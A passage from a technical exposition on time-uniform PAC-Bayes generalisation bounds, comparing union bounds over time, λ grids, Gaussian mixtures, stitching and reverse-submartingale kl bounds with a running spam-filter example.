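For a fixed λ, the time-uniform bound and Catoni's bound have the same slack at every sample size. With the λ that is best for n = 1,000, the time-uniform bound therefore equals Catoni's best bound at that sample size. As Chugg and colleagues point out, it also gives a nontrivial guarantee at every other sample size.

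Catoni's bound has an advantage only when the analyst knows the final sample size in advance and can choose λ to suit it. The time-uniform bound uses the same λ at every sample size and becomes looser as t moves away from 1,000 in either direction. An analyst can use the best λ at each sample size by applying a separate fixed-sample bound at every t and combining them with a union bound over time, which adds up the failure probabilities. The bound at sample size t can be given failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)), the same division of δ used for changing priors.

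The smaller allowance adds log(t(t + 1)) to KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) in the numerator of the slack. The table gives the slack for KL(ρ‖π) = 5 nats and δ = 0.05. At t = 1,000, the added term is 13.8 nats, more than the 8.0 nats from the other two terms together.

| Sample size | Fixed-sample bound planned for that size | Time-uniform bound, λ set for 1,000 | Union bound over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.348 | 0.293 |
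| 500 | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| 2,000 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

Each bound in the first column is valid only if the analyst fixed that sample size in advance. The bounds in the other two columns hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Between about 150 and 11,000 messages, the single supermartingale gives less slack than the union bound over time. Outside that range, the union bound gives less. As the number of messages grows, the union bound's slack goes to zero, while the single supermartingale's slack levels off at 0.0316 because its λ is fixed.

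The union bound over time is loose for the same reason as a union bound over near-copies of a rule. The averages at 1,000 and 1,001 messages share 1,000 losses, so if the bound fails at one size, it very likely fails at the other, yet the union bound adds the two failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. Ville's inequality avoids this double counting by bounding one process over all times, but λ then can't be re-tuned for the whole sum at each t.

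No other way of dividing δ makes much difference. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) uses 6δ/(π²t²), which adds 14.3 nats at 1,000 messages. It also cites δ/(t log²(6t)), which adds 11.2 nats and brings the slack down to 0.098. The allowances for all sample sizes must have a finite sum, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so no division can keep the added nats within log t plus a constant at every sample size.

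### Who takes the union bound over time

Chugg and colleagues reject naive union bounds over time as falling short "theoretically, practically, and aesthetically". Several papers still use them, though their reasons vary.

In *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits*, Seldin, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2011) needed a guarantee in every round of a sequential decision problem, where the algorithm uses the results so far to pick its next distribution over actions. They control a martingale for each hypothesis with a compensator based on the martingale's variance. At each t they run the fixed-sample PAC-Bayes proof with failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)). This adds log(t(t + 1)) to the log(1/δ) term, and they round the addition up to 2 log(t + 1).

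This route lets λ_t and the prior change with t, provided the analyst fixes the whole sequence in advance. Re-tuning λ for the whole sum keeps the bound valid, because the proof applies Markov's inequality separately at each sample size and the union bound covers all of them. Seldin and colleagues choose λ_t for each round from their bounds on the divergence and the variance. A companion paper, *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011), proves related results that hold at a single sample size, using a union bound only over a grid of λ values.

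Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues turn the method into a general theorem, which they call "folklore". Suppose that for each n and each δ, some bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound at each n uses 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ, then the bounds hold at all n together with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes one line, adding the failure probabilities to get a total of at most δ. The theorem's strength is that it requires no supermartingale.

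The ghost-sample bound for the link filter lacks the usual supermartingale, but we can make it hold at all sample sizes by applying it at every n with failure probability δ/(n(n + 1)). This raises the slack at 1,000 messages from 0.146 to 0.221.

The theorem adds little slack only for bounds that depend on δ through log(1/δ). Some bounds for heavy-tailed losses have a slack proportional to 1/√(δn). Replacing δ with δ/(n(n + 1)) multiplies that slack by about n, so it grows with the sample size instead of shrinking.

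From the logarithmic case, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that supermartingales and Ville's inequality only remove a log factor, and that they mainly help with dependent data. How much the log factor matters depends on the divergence. In the running case, it is the difference between 0.063 and 0.104. For a neural network whose posterior is 5,000 nats from the prior, with 60,000 images, the best fixed-sample slack is 0.2042, and the union bound over time raises it only to 0.2046. The factor can matter more in sequential decision problems, where the algorithm acts on its confidence sets. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* states that time-uniform sets remove a factor of log n by avoiding the union bound, although the large improvement in its experiments also reflects other changes to the sets.

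The claim about dependent data is less convincing. A union bound makes no assumption about dependence, so it can extend a fixed-sample bound to every sample size whether the data are dependent or independent. Seldin and colleagues had already done this with a bound for martingales that holds at each fixed t. The step-by-step check of the conditional means handles the dependence, and it works equally well with Markov's inequality.

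Enabe and Provasi combine the union bound with geometric epochs. They divide the sample sizes from some minimum onward into epochs, each b times as long as the one before. They give each epoch a share of δ and split that share equally among the sample sizes in the epoch. They then apply McAllester's bound at each sample size with that size's share of δ.

In the experiments, the first block starts at 100 observations and b is 2. A sample size of 1,000 then falls in the block from 800 to 1,599, which contains 800 sample sizes and receives δ/16. Splitting δ this way adds log(16 × 800), or about 9.5 nats. With the divergence and δ of the running case and weighted losses in [0, 1], the slack rises from 0.092 for McAllester's fixed-sample bound to 0.115. The added term is smaller than 13.8 nats because no part of δ is assigned to sample sizes below 100.

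The terms in their theorem don't support the √(log log t) overhead given in their introduction. A block's share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the number of sample sizes in it grows in proportion to t, so the added nats grow like 2 log t, as in the plain union bound. Geometric blocks save more only if a single inequality covers a whole block, as Ville's inequality does in the stitching method.

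An analyst who can name a few dates in advance can use the simpler method of dividing δ among them. With checks planned at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 messages, each receives δ/3, which adds log 3, or 1.1 nats. If each check uses its own best λ, the slacks are 0.213, 0.067 and 0.021. Enabe and Provasi regard this kind of division as valid but conservative. With only three checks, however, it is much tighter than the time-uniform bound at 100 and 10,000 messages, and almost as tight at 1,000. It gives no guarantee at 463 messages or at 1,720, where the analyst in the earlier example wanted to stop.

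## How is λ chosen, and what does the choice cost?

An analyst who names three dates in advance can give each date its own λ. Without such a list, the choice is harder because the best λ depends on the sample size at which the analyst will stop. It also depends on the posterior's divergence from the prior, which is unknown until training ends.

### What a wrong λ costs

With one fixed λ, the slack of the time-uniform bound after t messages is λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt), which is smallest at

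λ* = √(8(KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/t).

In the running case, λ* is 0.80 at 100 messages, 0.253 at 1,000, and 0.08 at 10,000. If training moves the posterior 50 nats from the prior instead of 5, λ* at 1,000 messages rises to 0.65.

A moderately wrong guess at λ* loosens the bound only slightly. If λ is c times λ*, the slack is (c + 1/c)/2 times its minimum. An error of a factor of 2 in either direction therefore adds 25% to the slack, while a factor of 10 multiplies it by about 5.

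The analyst can find the best λ in advance if the sample size is planned and the posterior puts all its weight on one rule h. The divergence is then log(1/π(h)), which the analyst can compute before seeing any mail. Each rule can have its own multiplier λ(h), fixed in advance, because the prior average Σ π(h)M_t(h) is still a supermartingale. Every single rule can therefore have its ideal λ without loosening the bound. Choosing λ is harder for posteriors that spread their weight over several rules and for unplanned sample sizes.

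The theorem requires λ to be fixed before ρ and t are known, so inserting λ* into the bound afterwards is invalid. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that some published bounds do this without accounting for the choice.

The objection does not apply if a bound holds for all λ at once. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies language models that grade text, minimises its bound over λ on the same data used for the certificate. This is valid because the minimum over λ is part of the theorem. According to the paper, the same step would require a union bound with Catoni's bound.

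At a fixed sample size, a sharpened version of McAllester's bound due to Andreas Maurer has this property. Its slack is √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n)), and for any A > 0,

√(A/(2n)) = min over λ > 0 of { λ/8 + A/(λn) }.

Maurer's bound is Catoni's bound holding for every λ simultaneously, with an extra log(2√n) in the numerator. At n = 1,000, this term adds 4.1 nats and raises the slack from 0.063 to 0.078.

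The analyst can also optimise ρ and λ in turn with a bound of this kind. Seldin describes a procedure for a related bound that alternates between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current λ and finding the best λ for that posterior. Every step lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, so its values converge. They may not converge to the lowest possible value, because the bound is convex in ρ and in λ separately but not jointly.

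### A grid of values

The simplest remedy is to fix L values of λ in advance, give each a failure probability of δ/L, and use whichever gives the smallest bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t, all ρ and all λ in the grid,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(L/δ))/(λt).

A union bound over L values of λ adds log L nats to the complexity term. As with hypotheses, one could instead average the L supermartingales and apply Ville's inequality once, which gives a bound at least as tight.

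The spacing of the grid determines L. For a fixed sample size n, Alquier compares an arithmetic grid, whose values are equally spaced, with a geometric grid, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. L is about log n for the arithmetic grid and log log n for the geometric grid, or 6.9 and 1.9 nats at n = 1,000. The geometric grid is enough because the slack depends only on the ratio of λ to λ*.

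Since λ* is four times the smallest slack, it is below 4 whenever the bound is nonvacuous. For δ = 0.05 and up to a million messages, it is at least 0.0049, whatever the divergence. A grid of ten values that starts at 2.83 and halves each time down to 0.0055 therefore always contains a λ within a factor of √2 of the best one, and the mismatch adds at most 6% to the slack. Allowing for all ten values adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the log(1/δ) term. In the running case, the analyst uses λ = 0.354 and gets a slack of 0.073.

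The same grid handles an unknown divergence and an unknown sample size, because both affect λ* only through the ratio (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/t. The best λ can also depend on other unknown quantities, such as how quickly the dependence on past observations fades when the data come from a Markov chain. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) estimates that speed from the data and chooses λ from a finite grid, which again adds a log L term.

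### A predictable sequence

The second remedy lets λ change as messages arrive. If every λ_i is predictable and the conditional mean of the loss is always R(h), then dividing the general inequality by the sum of the λ_i gives, for all t and ρ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ (Σ λ_i E_ρ[ℓ_i]) / (Σ λ_i) + (Σ λ_i²/8 + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)) / (Σ λ_i),

with all sums running from i = 1 to t. The first term on the right is a weighted empirical risk. If the λ_i decrease, early messages count for more than late ones.

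A natural choice is λ_i = c/√i, since λ* falls in proportion to 1/√t. The sum of the λ_i then grows like 2c√t and the sum of their squares like c² log t, so the slack shrinks at the rate log t/√t. In the running case, the best constant for 1,000 messages is c = 2.92, which gives a slack of 0.089. λ_i can also depend on the divergence of the previous posterior, ρ_{i−1}, which is known when λ_i is chosen. But multipliers already used can't be changed, so if the divergence jumps late, the earlier messages will have been weighted for a smaller divergence.

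If the conditional means change, the sequence of λ values bounds their weighted average rather than their plain average. Suppose a rule errs on 10% of the first 500 messages, then on 30% of the next 500 because spammers adapt. Its average risk over the 1,000 messages is 0.20. With weights proportional to 1/√i, the first half carries 70% of the total weight, so the weighted average risk is only 0.16, and a bound on it does not bound the plain average. Chugg and colleagues conclude that λ should be constant when the mean changes, and they use stitching when they also want the slack to shrink to zero. Using a grid of constant values or averaging over λ also bounds the plain average of the conditional means.

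### Averaging over λ with a Gaussian

The proof already averages the supermartingales over hypotheses, and it can average them over λ in the same way. Write S_t(h) = t(R(h) − R̂_t(h)) for the summed gap. Hoeffding's lemma holds for negative λ as well as positive, so exp(λS_t(h) − λ²t/8) is a supermartingale for every real λ. Let λ have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, whose density is exp(−λ²/8)/√(8π). For a fixed h, the average is

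A_t(h) = ∫ exp(λS_t(h) − λ²t/8 − λ²/8) dλ / √(8π).

Completing the square in the exponent gives

λS_t − λ²(t + 1)/8 = 2S_t²/(t + 1) − ((t + 1)/8)(λ − 4S_t/(t + 1))².

The first term doesn't involve λ and comes out of the integral. The second leaves a Gaussian integral equal to √(8π/(t + 1)). Hence

A_t(h) = exp(2S_t(h)²/(t + 1)) / √(t + 1).

By Tonelli's theorem, A_t(h) is a supermartingale, and it starts at 1. The remaining steps are the familiar ones. The average of A_t(h) under the prior stays below 1/δ at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. On that event, the change of measure with f = log A_t gives, for all t and ρ,

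2E_ρ[S_t²]/(t + 1) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(√(t + 1)/δ).

By Jensen's inequality, (E_ρ[S_t])² is at most E_ρ[S_t²]. Dividing by t² and taking the square root yields

|E_ρ[R − R̂_t]| ≤ √( (1 + 1/t)/(2t) · (KL(ρ‖π) + log(√(t + 1)/δ)) ).

No λ remains, and the bound is two-sided: it also limits how far the empirical risk can exceed the true one. In the running case the slack is 0.076, which is slightly less than the 0.078 of Maurer's bound, although Maurer's bound in this form holds at only one sample size. (It is a simplification of a tighter inequality, so the comparison flatters the Gaussian average.)

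Most of the integral's value comes from multipliers near 4S_t(h)/(t + 1), which is almost exactly the ideal λ for the gap observed for rule h. These multipliers lie in a band about 1/√(t + 1) times as wide as the original Gaussian. Because only that share of the average contributes much, the logarithm of the integral is about log √(t + 1) lower than it would be if the analyst had used the ideal λ from the start. At 1,000 messages, the difference is about 3.5 nats.

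Two adjustments reduce the slack a little. An analyst who needs only an upper bound on the risk can average over positive λ alone, which saves nearly log 2 and gives 0.073. The analyst can also choose the variance. In the running case, the best variance for 1,000 messages is 0.076. A two-sided average with that variance gives 0.071 and remains valid at every other sample size.

### A missing factor of two

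Chugg and colleagues state a Gaussian-mixture bound of this kind, but with an error. Let D be the summed gap, γ² the variance of the Gaussian, and H the sum of the constants that stand in for the variances of the losses, so H = t/4 for losses in [0, 1]. The exponent after integration should be γ²D²/(2(1 + γ²H)). The proof of Lemma A.1 in the fifth version of the preprint has this expression at first, but then omits the factor of 2 in the denominator.

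The error carries over to Corollary 4.3 of the preprint, which is Corollary 9 in the journal. With β for the variance and s_t = 1 + βt/4, the two limits on E_ρ[S_t] are:

- As printed: √( (s_t/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(s_t/δ)) )
- Corrected: √( (2s_t/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(√s_t/δ)) )

The printed logarithm is larger than necessary, but not by enough to make up for the missing 2. Suppose 1,024 rules each err independently on half of all mail, with a uniform prior, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.04. At 1,000 messages, the printed limit for a posterior on a single rule is 58.2, a slack of 0.058 per message. The probability that some rule exceeds this limit is about 10%, although the corollary allows only 5% for all sample sizes together. The corrected limit is 78.2.

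Chugg and colleagues also claim that a suitable β makes their bound tighter than McAllester's by a factor of √2 at a chosen sample size n. They quote McAllester's slack as √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))). With the same β, namely 4(n − 1)/n, the corrected bound gives

√( (KL(ρ‖π) + log(√n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

The denominator is the same as McAllester's, so the gain of √2 disappears. The only remaining gain is the smaller logarithm, which reduces the slack from 0.086 to 0.076 in the running case and matters less as the divergence grows. Their other time-uniform version of McAllester's bound, with slack √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(t/δ))/t), is loose enough that it still holds after the correction for t ≥ 4. The journal's page listed no erratum for this error either.

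### Stitching

Stitching divides time into blocks that grow geometrically and gives each its own λ. Let block k run from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1 messages, with a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and tune λ_k to the middle of the block:

λ_k = √( 8(K + log((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ)) / (√2 · 2^k) ),

where K is a guess at the divergence. The sample size is never more than a factor of √2 from the middle, so if the guess is right, the mismatch adds at most 1.5% to the slack. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every block k, every t in it and every ρ,

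E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_t] + λ_k/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log((k + 1)(k + 2)/δ))/(λ_k t).

Since k is at most log₂ t, the added term grows only like 2 log log t. At 1,000 messages, k is 9, the added term is log 110 (4.7 nats), and the slack is 0.081. Chugg and colleagues' explicit stitched bound uses different constants and gives a slack of about 0.083.

Here, one failure probability covers a whole block. Enabe and Provasi instead divide each block's share among its sample sizes, which adds 9.5 nats at a sample size of 1,000. Using their blocks with one supermartingale per block and the shares above adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, and the slack is 0.074.

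A poor guess for K does limited harm, because the analyst can switch to a different λ_k later. Each λ_k belongs to a supermartingale that runs from the first message onwards, so its inequality holds at every t, even outside its block. Suppose K is 5 but the posterior is 50 nats from the prior. At 1,000 messages, λ_9 gives a slack of 0.201. Switching to the larger λ_7, meant for 128 to 255 messages, reduces the slack to 0.170, close to the 0.163 of an ideal λ. In this setting, stitching is an infinite geometric grid with slowly shrinking shares of δ, and the blocks are only a guide to which value to try first.

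The table gives each method's slack in the running case, with the divergence fixed at 5 nats. The bounds in the first two rows hold at a single sample size chosen in advance, and the others hold at all sample sizes.

| Method | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 10,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample, ideal λ | 0.200 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.0063 |
| Fixed-sample, Maurer's constant | 0.234 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0.0085 |
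| One λ, set for 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.0319 |
| Grid of ten values | 0.234 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.0074 |
| Predictable λ_i = 2.92/√i | 0.249 | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.0113 |
| Gaussian average, variance 4 | 0.228 | 0.076 | 0.025 | 0.0083 |
| Stitching, doubling blocks | 0.245 | 0.081 | 0.026 | 0.0083 |

The plain grid is a strong choice for an analyst who can set an upper limit on the sample size. It does poorly only beyond a million messages, where its slack levels off near 0.0007 because the grid contains no smaller λ. The Gaussian average requires neither an upper limit nor a guess. Stitching has less slack than the Gaussian average only after about 100,000 messages, and the difference stays small for a long time after that.

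### A limit on every time-uniform bound

In the long run, the log log t of stitching is the best possible rate. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, which already defeated the analyst who rechecked Hoeffding's bound. For a single rule that errs on half of all mail independently, the losses have variance 1/4, and the law implies that the gap R(h) − R̂_t(h) exceeds

(1 − ε)√(log log t/(2t))

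at infinitely many sample sizes with probability 1, for any ε > 0. A bound whose slack stayed below this curve from some point on would therefore fail with certainty. A PAC-Bayes bound has to cover a class that consists of this one rule, so it can't shrink faster either.

The law applies only in the long run. At 1,000 messages the curve is at 0.031, half the slack of the ideal λ. In practice log log t is almost constant, rising from 1.9 at a thousand messages to 3.3 at a trillion. Over the same range, the log √(t + 1) that the Gaussian average adds rises from 3.5 to 13.8 nats, so the Gaussian average's slack shrinks at the slower rate √(log t/t).

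The Gaussian is too slow because it spreads its weight evenly near zero, where the useful values of λ lie once t is large. The values of λ around 1/√t together get a weight of only about 1/√t. A distribution that gives comparable weight to each halving of λ would do better, because λ reaches 1/√t after only about ½ log₂ t halvings.

### Balsubramani's bound

*PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures* (Balsubramani, 2015) used such a distribution to prove the first PAC-Bayes bound that reaches the iterated-logarithm rate at all times. The best λ depends on the posterior and on the random time at which a bound might fail. Earlier PAC-Bayes work for martingales handled the dependence on the posterior with a grid and a union bound. Balsubramani observed that both dependences pose the same problem and that averaging over λ solves it. The density is proportional to 1/(|λ| log²(1/|λ|))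 for |λ| up to e^−2, so values of λ near 1/√t get roughly 1/log² t of the probability, which adds a term of about 2 log log t.

The theorem applies to any martingales S_t(h) whose steps are at most e² in size. Let V_t(h) be the sum of the conditional variances of the steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all t after a starting time,

|E_ρ[S_t]| ≤ √( 6(e − 2)E_ρ[V_t] · (2 log log(3(e − 2)E_ρ[V_t]/|E_ρ[S_t]|) + log(2/δ) + KL(ρ‖π)) ).

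The unknown E_ρ[S_t] appears on both sides, but on the right it is inside a double logarithm and can be replaced by 1 when it is larger than 1. The guarantee begins at the first t at which E_ρ[V_t] is large enough compared with the divergence. For spam losses of variance 1/4, this would happen only after about 7,100 messages. But the steps of the summed gap are at most 1, so the analyst can multiply them by e² before applying the theorem, and the guarantee then begins at 130 messages. In the running example, the slack at 1,000 messages is 0.110.

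That is considerably worse than the Gaussian average. Balsubramani calls the bound optimal by the law of the iterated logarithm. Its rate is optimal, but for large t its leading term is about 2.1 times what the law requires. The bound's main advantage is that it uses V_t, which measures variance instead of the number of messages, so it can tighten when losses vary little.

### The price of anytime validity

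A result from November 2026 settles, for statistical tests, a version of the question of whether validity at every sample size always entails a loss of something like log log t. It concerns e-processes, nonnegative processes whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, under every distribution allowed by the hypothesis being tested. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an example. The tester rejects the hypothesis when the process reaches 1/δ, and measures power by the expected logarithm of the process when the hypothesis is false.

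For one planned sample size, a tester can build an e-process with the greatest possible power at that size. Koning and van Meer describe a similar result for tests as "anytime validity is free". Likewise, a PAC-Bayes bound with λ set for one sample size loses nothing at that size by being anytime-valid. Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, asks how much power a single e-process must give up to be nearly the best at every sample size up to T.

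In the main theorem, the hypothesis is that the data are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the alternative is that they have a smaller variance s², again with an unknown mean. In the worst case over that mean, the loss of power grows like (1 − s²) log log T, and one explicit e-process achieves this rate at every sample size. With s = 0.5, this term is about 2 nats at a million observations. The growth again comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, this time for the distance between the running average and the true mean. The best fixed-size test does not depend on that distance, but a stopping rule can end the test when the distance is unusually large.

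The loss depends on the problem, though. If the alternative has a variance of at least 1, the loss stays below a fixed limit for every T. There is no loss if the hypothesis being tested contains only one distribution. Corenflos does not directly prove anything about PAC-Bayes bounds, where the log log t term is unavoidable even for a class of one rule.

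## Can the tighter kl form hold at every sample size?

Every bound so far limits the difference between risk and empirical risk, with a compensator suited to a rule that errs half the time. An accurate rule's number of mistakes varies less, so a narrower margin should be possible. The best-known PAC-Bayes bound that achieves this compares the two error rates using KL divergence instead of subtraction. Its usual proof covers only one sample size, and the exponential in that proof is not a supermartingale.

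### Two biased coins

For p and q between 0 and 1, let

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that does so with probability q. Lower-case kl compares two error rates, whereas KL(ρ‖π) compares two distributions over hypotheses.

The fixed-sample kl bound applies to independent losses in [0, 1] from one distribution. For every prior π, sample size n and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ,

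kl(E_ρ[R̂_n] ‖ E_ρ[R]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

Here ξ(n) is the sum over k = 0, …, n of C(n, k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. It lies between √n and 2√n. According to Chugg and colleagues, John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the bound in 2001 with n in place of ξ(n), Andreas Maurer lowered this to 2√n in 2004, and Germain and colleagues stated the version with ξ(n) in 2015. At n = 1,000, the versions with n, 2√n and ξ(n) add 6.9, 4.1 and 3.7 nats, respectively.

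The upper bound on the risk is the largest q at which kl(E_ρ[R̂_n]‖q) is still within the limit. There is no general formula for q, but a computer can find it by bisection. In the running example, Maurer's constant gives a limit of 0.0121, and the table compares the resulting bound with its square-root form, whose slack is always 0.078.

| Average empirical risk | Risk bound, square-root form | Risk bound, kl form |
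|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 0.088 | 0.034 |
| 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.153 |
| 0.50 | 0.578 | 0.577 |

The square-root form follows from the kl form by Pinsker's inequality, 2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p‖q), which is nearly exact when both rates are close to one half and wasteful when they are small. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) points to a refined version, (p − q)²/(2q) ≤ kl(p‖q) for p < q, which is better when q is below 0.25. If B is the limit on kl, solving the refined inequality for q gives

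q ≤ p + √(2pB) + 2B.

When the empirical risk p is zero, the whole margin shrinks roughly like 1/n, because B does. With the square-root form, the margin shrinks only like 1/√n.

The constant ξ(n) remains even when the posterior equals the prior, meaning that nothing has been learned from the data. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compares the kl bound in this case with the Chernoff bound for a separate test set. They are the same except for an extra log(2√n)/n in the PAC-Bayes bound.

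### Why the forward argument stalls

For one hypothesis h, the fixed-sample proof uses the variable exp(n·kl(R̂_n(h)‖R(h))). With 0–1 losses, its mean is exactly ξ(n) for any risk p strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of k mistakes is C(n, k)p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), and the variable then equals (k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two cancels p. For other losses in [0, 1], the variable's mean is at most ξ(n) because the variable is convex in each loss. The proof then averages over the prior and applies Markov's inequality and the change of measure.

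Ville's inequality requires a supermartingale, which is a stronger condition than having the right mean at each sample size. The exponential of the summed gap was a product with one factor per message, so checking this condition only required examining the newest factor. But kl(R̂_t‖R) is a convex function of the running average, which combines the new loss with all the old ones, so the exponential no longer splits into one-step factors.

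Dividing by ξ(t) doesn't make the process a supermartingale. Suppose a rule has risk 1/2 and makes one mistake on the first two messages. Its empirical risk equals its true risk, so kl is zero and the normalised process is 1/ξ(2) = 0.400. After the third message, the empirical risk is either 1/3 or 2/3. In both cases the exponential is 32/27, and dividing by ξ(3) = 26/9 gives 0.410. The process therefore increases whether or not the rule makes a mistake on the third message, but a supermartingale can't increase in conditional expectation.

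### Reading the sample backwards

Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem by reversing time. They use a reverse filtration, which is a record that shrinks instead of growing. This record, E_t, contains the first t observations without their order and all later observations in order. It is like having the first t messages shuffled in a bag and the rest still in sequence. As t increases, more messages go into the bag and their order is lost.

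A process M_t that E_t determines is a reverse submartingale if

E[M_t | E_{t+1}] ≥ M_{t+1}.

The process rises on average when read backward in time, so its mean falls or stays level going forward, as a supermartingale's does.

The method comes from Manole and Ramdas (2021), in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences*, who used it to estimate distances between distributions from growing samples. (They credit David Pollard with a related observation in 1981.) For the empirical risk, the proof takes only a few lines. The observations have to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Given a bag of t losses, each is then equally likely to have been the last to arrive. Let R̂_t^(−i) be the average of the losses that remain when we take out the i-th. Every loss appears in t − 1 of these t averages, so their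 mean is R̂_t. For any convex function φ, Jensen's inequality gives

E[φ(R̂_{t−1}) | E_t] = (1/t) Σ φ(R̂_t^(−i)) ≥ φ((1/t) Σ R̂_t^(−i)) = φ(R̂_t).

This is the leave-one-out property, which means that φ(R̂_t) is a reverse submartingale. We can take φ(x) = exp(n·kl(x‖R(h))) with n fixed, without any factorisation, because the exponential of a convex function is convex.

Such processes have their own version of Ville's inequality. If M_t is a nonnegative reverse submartingale, then for every starting time n and every u > 0,

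P(M_t ≥ u for some t ≥ n) ≤ E[M_n]/u.

The proof runs the process backwards from a horizon T to n. Let σ be the first time, counting backwards, at which M_σ ≥ u. From σ back to n the process rises on average, so on the paths that cross u, the mean of M_n is at least the mean of M_σ. Hence E[M_n] ≥ u·P(M_t ≥ u for some t between n and T), and T can then grow without limit. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the statement is identical to the forward one. In both, the mean on the right is taken at the earliest time covered, which a reverse process reaches last.

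### A frozen bound and a stitched one

Averages over the prior are again reverse submartingales, and the change of measure works as before. At t = n the process exp(n·kl(R̂_t(h)‖R(h))) has mean at most ξ(n). For independent data, Chugg and colleagues therefore obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ n and all ρ,

E_ρ[kl(R̂_t‖R)] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

At t = n this bound is at least as strong as the fixed-sample bound, because kl is jointly convex and so kl(E_ρ[R̂_t]‖E_ρ[R]) is at most the average on the left-hand side. If an analyst plans for 1,000 messages and then collects more, the guarantee stays valid and the right-hand side does not grow, but it does not shrink either. At 4,000 messages it is still 0.0117 in the running example, nearly four times the 0.0031 of a bound planned for 4,000.

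For a bound that shrinks, they use stitching with blocks that double in length. The block that starts at 2^k gets a share δ/(1.645(k + 1)²) of the failure probability, where 1.645 is the sum of 1/j² over all j. Writing t̄ for the start of the block containing t, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all ρ,

E_ρ[kl(R̂_t‖R)] ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(t̄)/δ) + 2 log log₂(2t) + 0.5)/t̄.

The iterated logarithm adds little to the bound, but dividing by t̄ loosens it noticeably. At 1,000 messages, t̄ is only 512 and the right-hand side is 0.033. It stays at 0.033 through 1,023 messages, then drops to 0.017 at 1,024. Shorter blocks narrow the gap between t̄ and the number of messages, but δ must be split among more of them. If each block is 10% longer than the one before, the right-hand side at 1,000 messages is about 0.022.

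### A forward supermartingale after all

The stalled process does have a forward substitute. Write p for R(h), assumed to be strictly between 0 and 1, and let q be the bias of a second coin. The likelihood ratio of coin q against coin p, extended to losses in [0, 1], is

L_t(q, h) = product over i ≤ t of (q/p)^(ℓ_i) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(1−ℓ_i).

The exponential exp(t·kl(R̂_t‖p)) is the largest value of L_t(q, h) over all q, reached at q = R̂_t. That best q moves with every message, which is why the process fails to be a supermartingale. For a q fixed in advance, there is no such problem. Each factor is a convex function of the loss, so it lies below the straight line that joins its values at 0 and 1:

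(q/p)^ℓ · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))^(1−ℓ) ≤ ℓ·q/p + (1 − ℓ)·(1 − q)/(1 − p).

The loss has mean p given the past, so the right-hand side has mean q + (1 − q) = 1. Therefore L_t(q, h) is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1. This argument requires only that the next loss always has mean R(h) given the past, so the losses need not be exchangeable.

This is the earlier exponential process with a better compensator. With λ = log(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))), each factor becomes exp(λ(p − ℓ) − g(λ)), where g is the function that Hoeffding's lemma bounded above by λ²/8. For 0–1 losses the process is now an exact martingale, so it no longer has the downward drift that made Ville's inequality so loose for a rule with risk 0.1. However, the compensator now depends on the unknown risk, so one has to invert kl to isolate it.

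What remains is to average over q, for which the Beta(½, ½) distribution is convenient. Its density is 1/(π√(q(1 − q))), where π, here and in the constants below, is the number 3.14… and not the prior. Write S = tR̂_t(h) for the total loss. The Beta integral gives

A_t(h) = Γ(S + ½)Γ(t − S + ½) / (πΓ(t + 1) · p^S(1 − p)^(t−S)),

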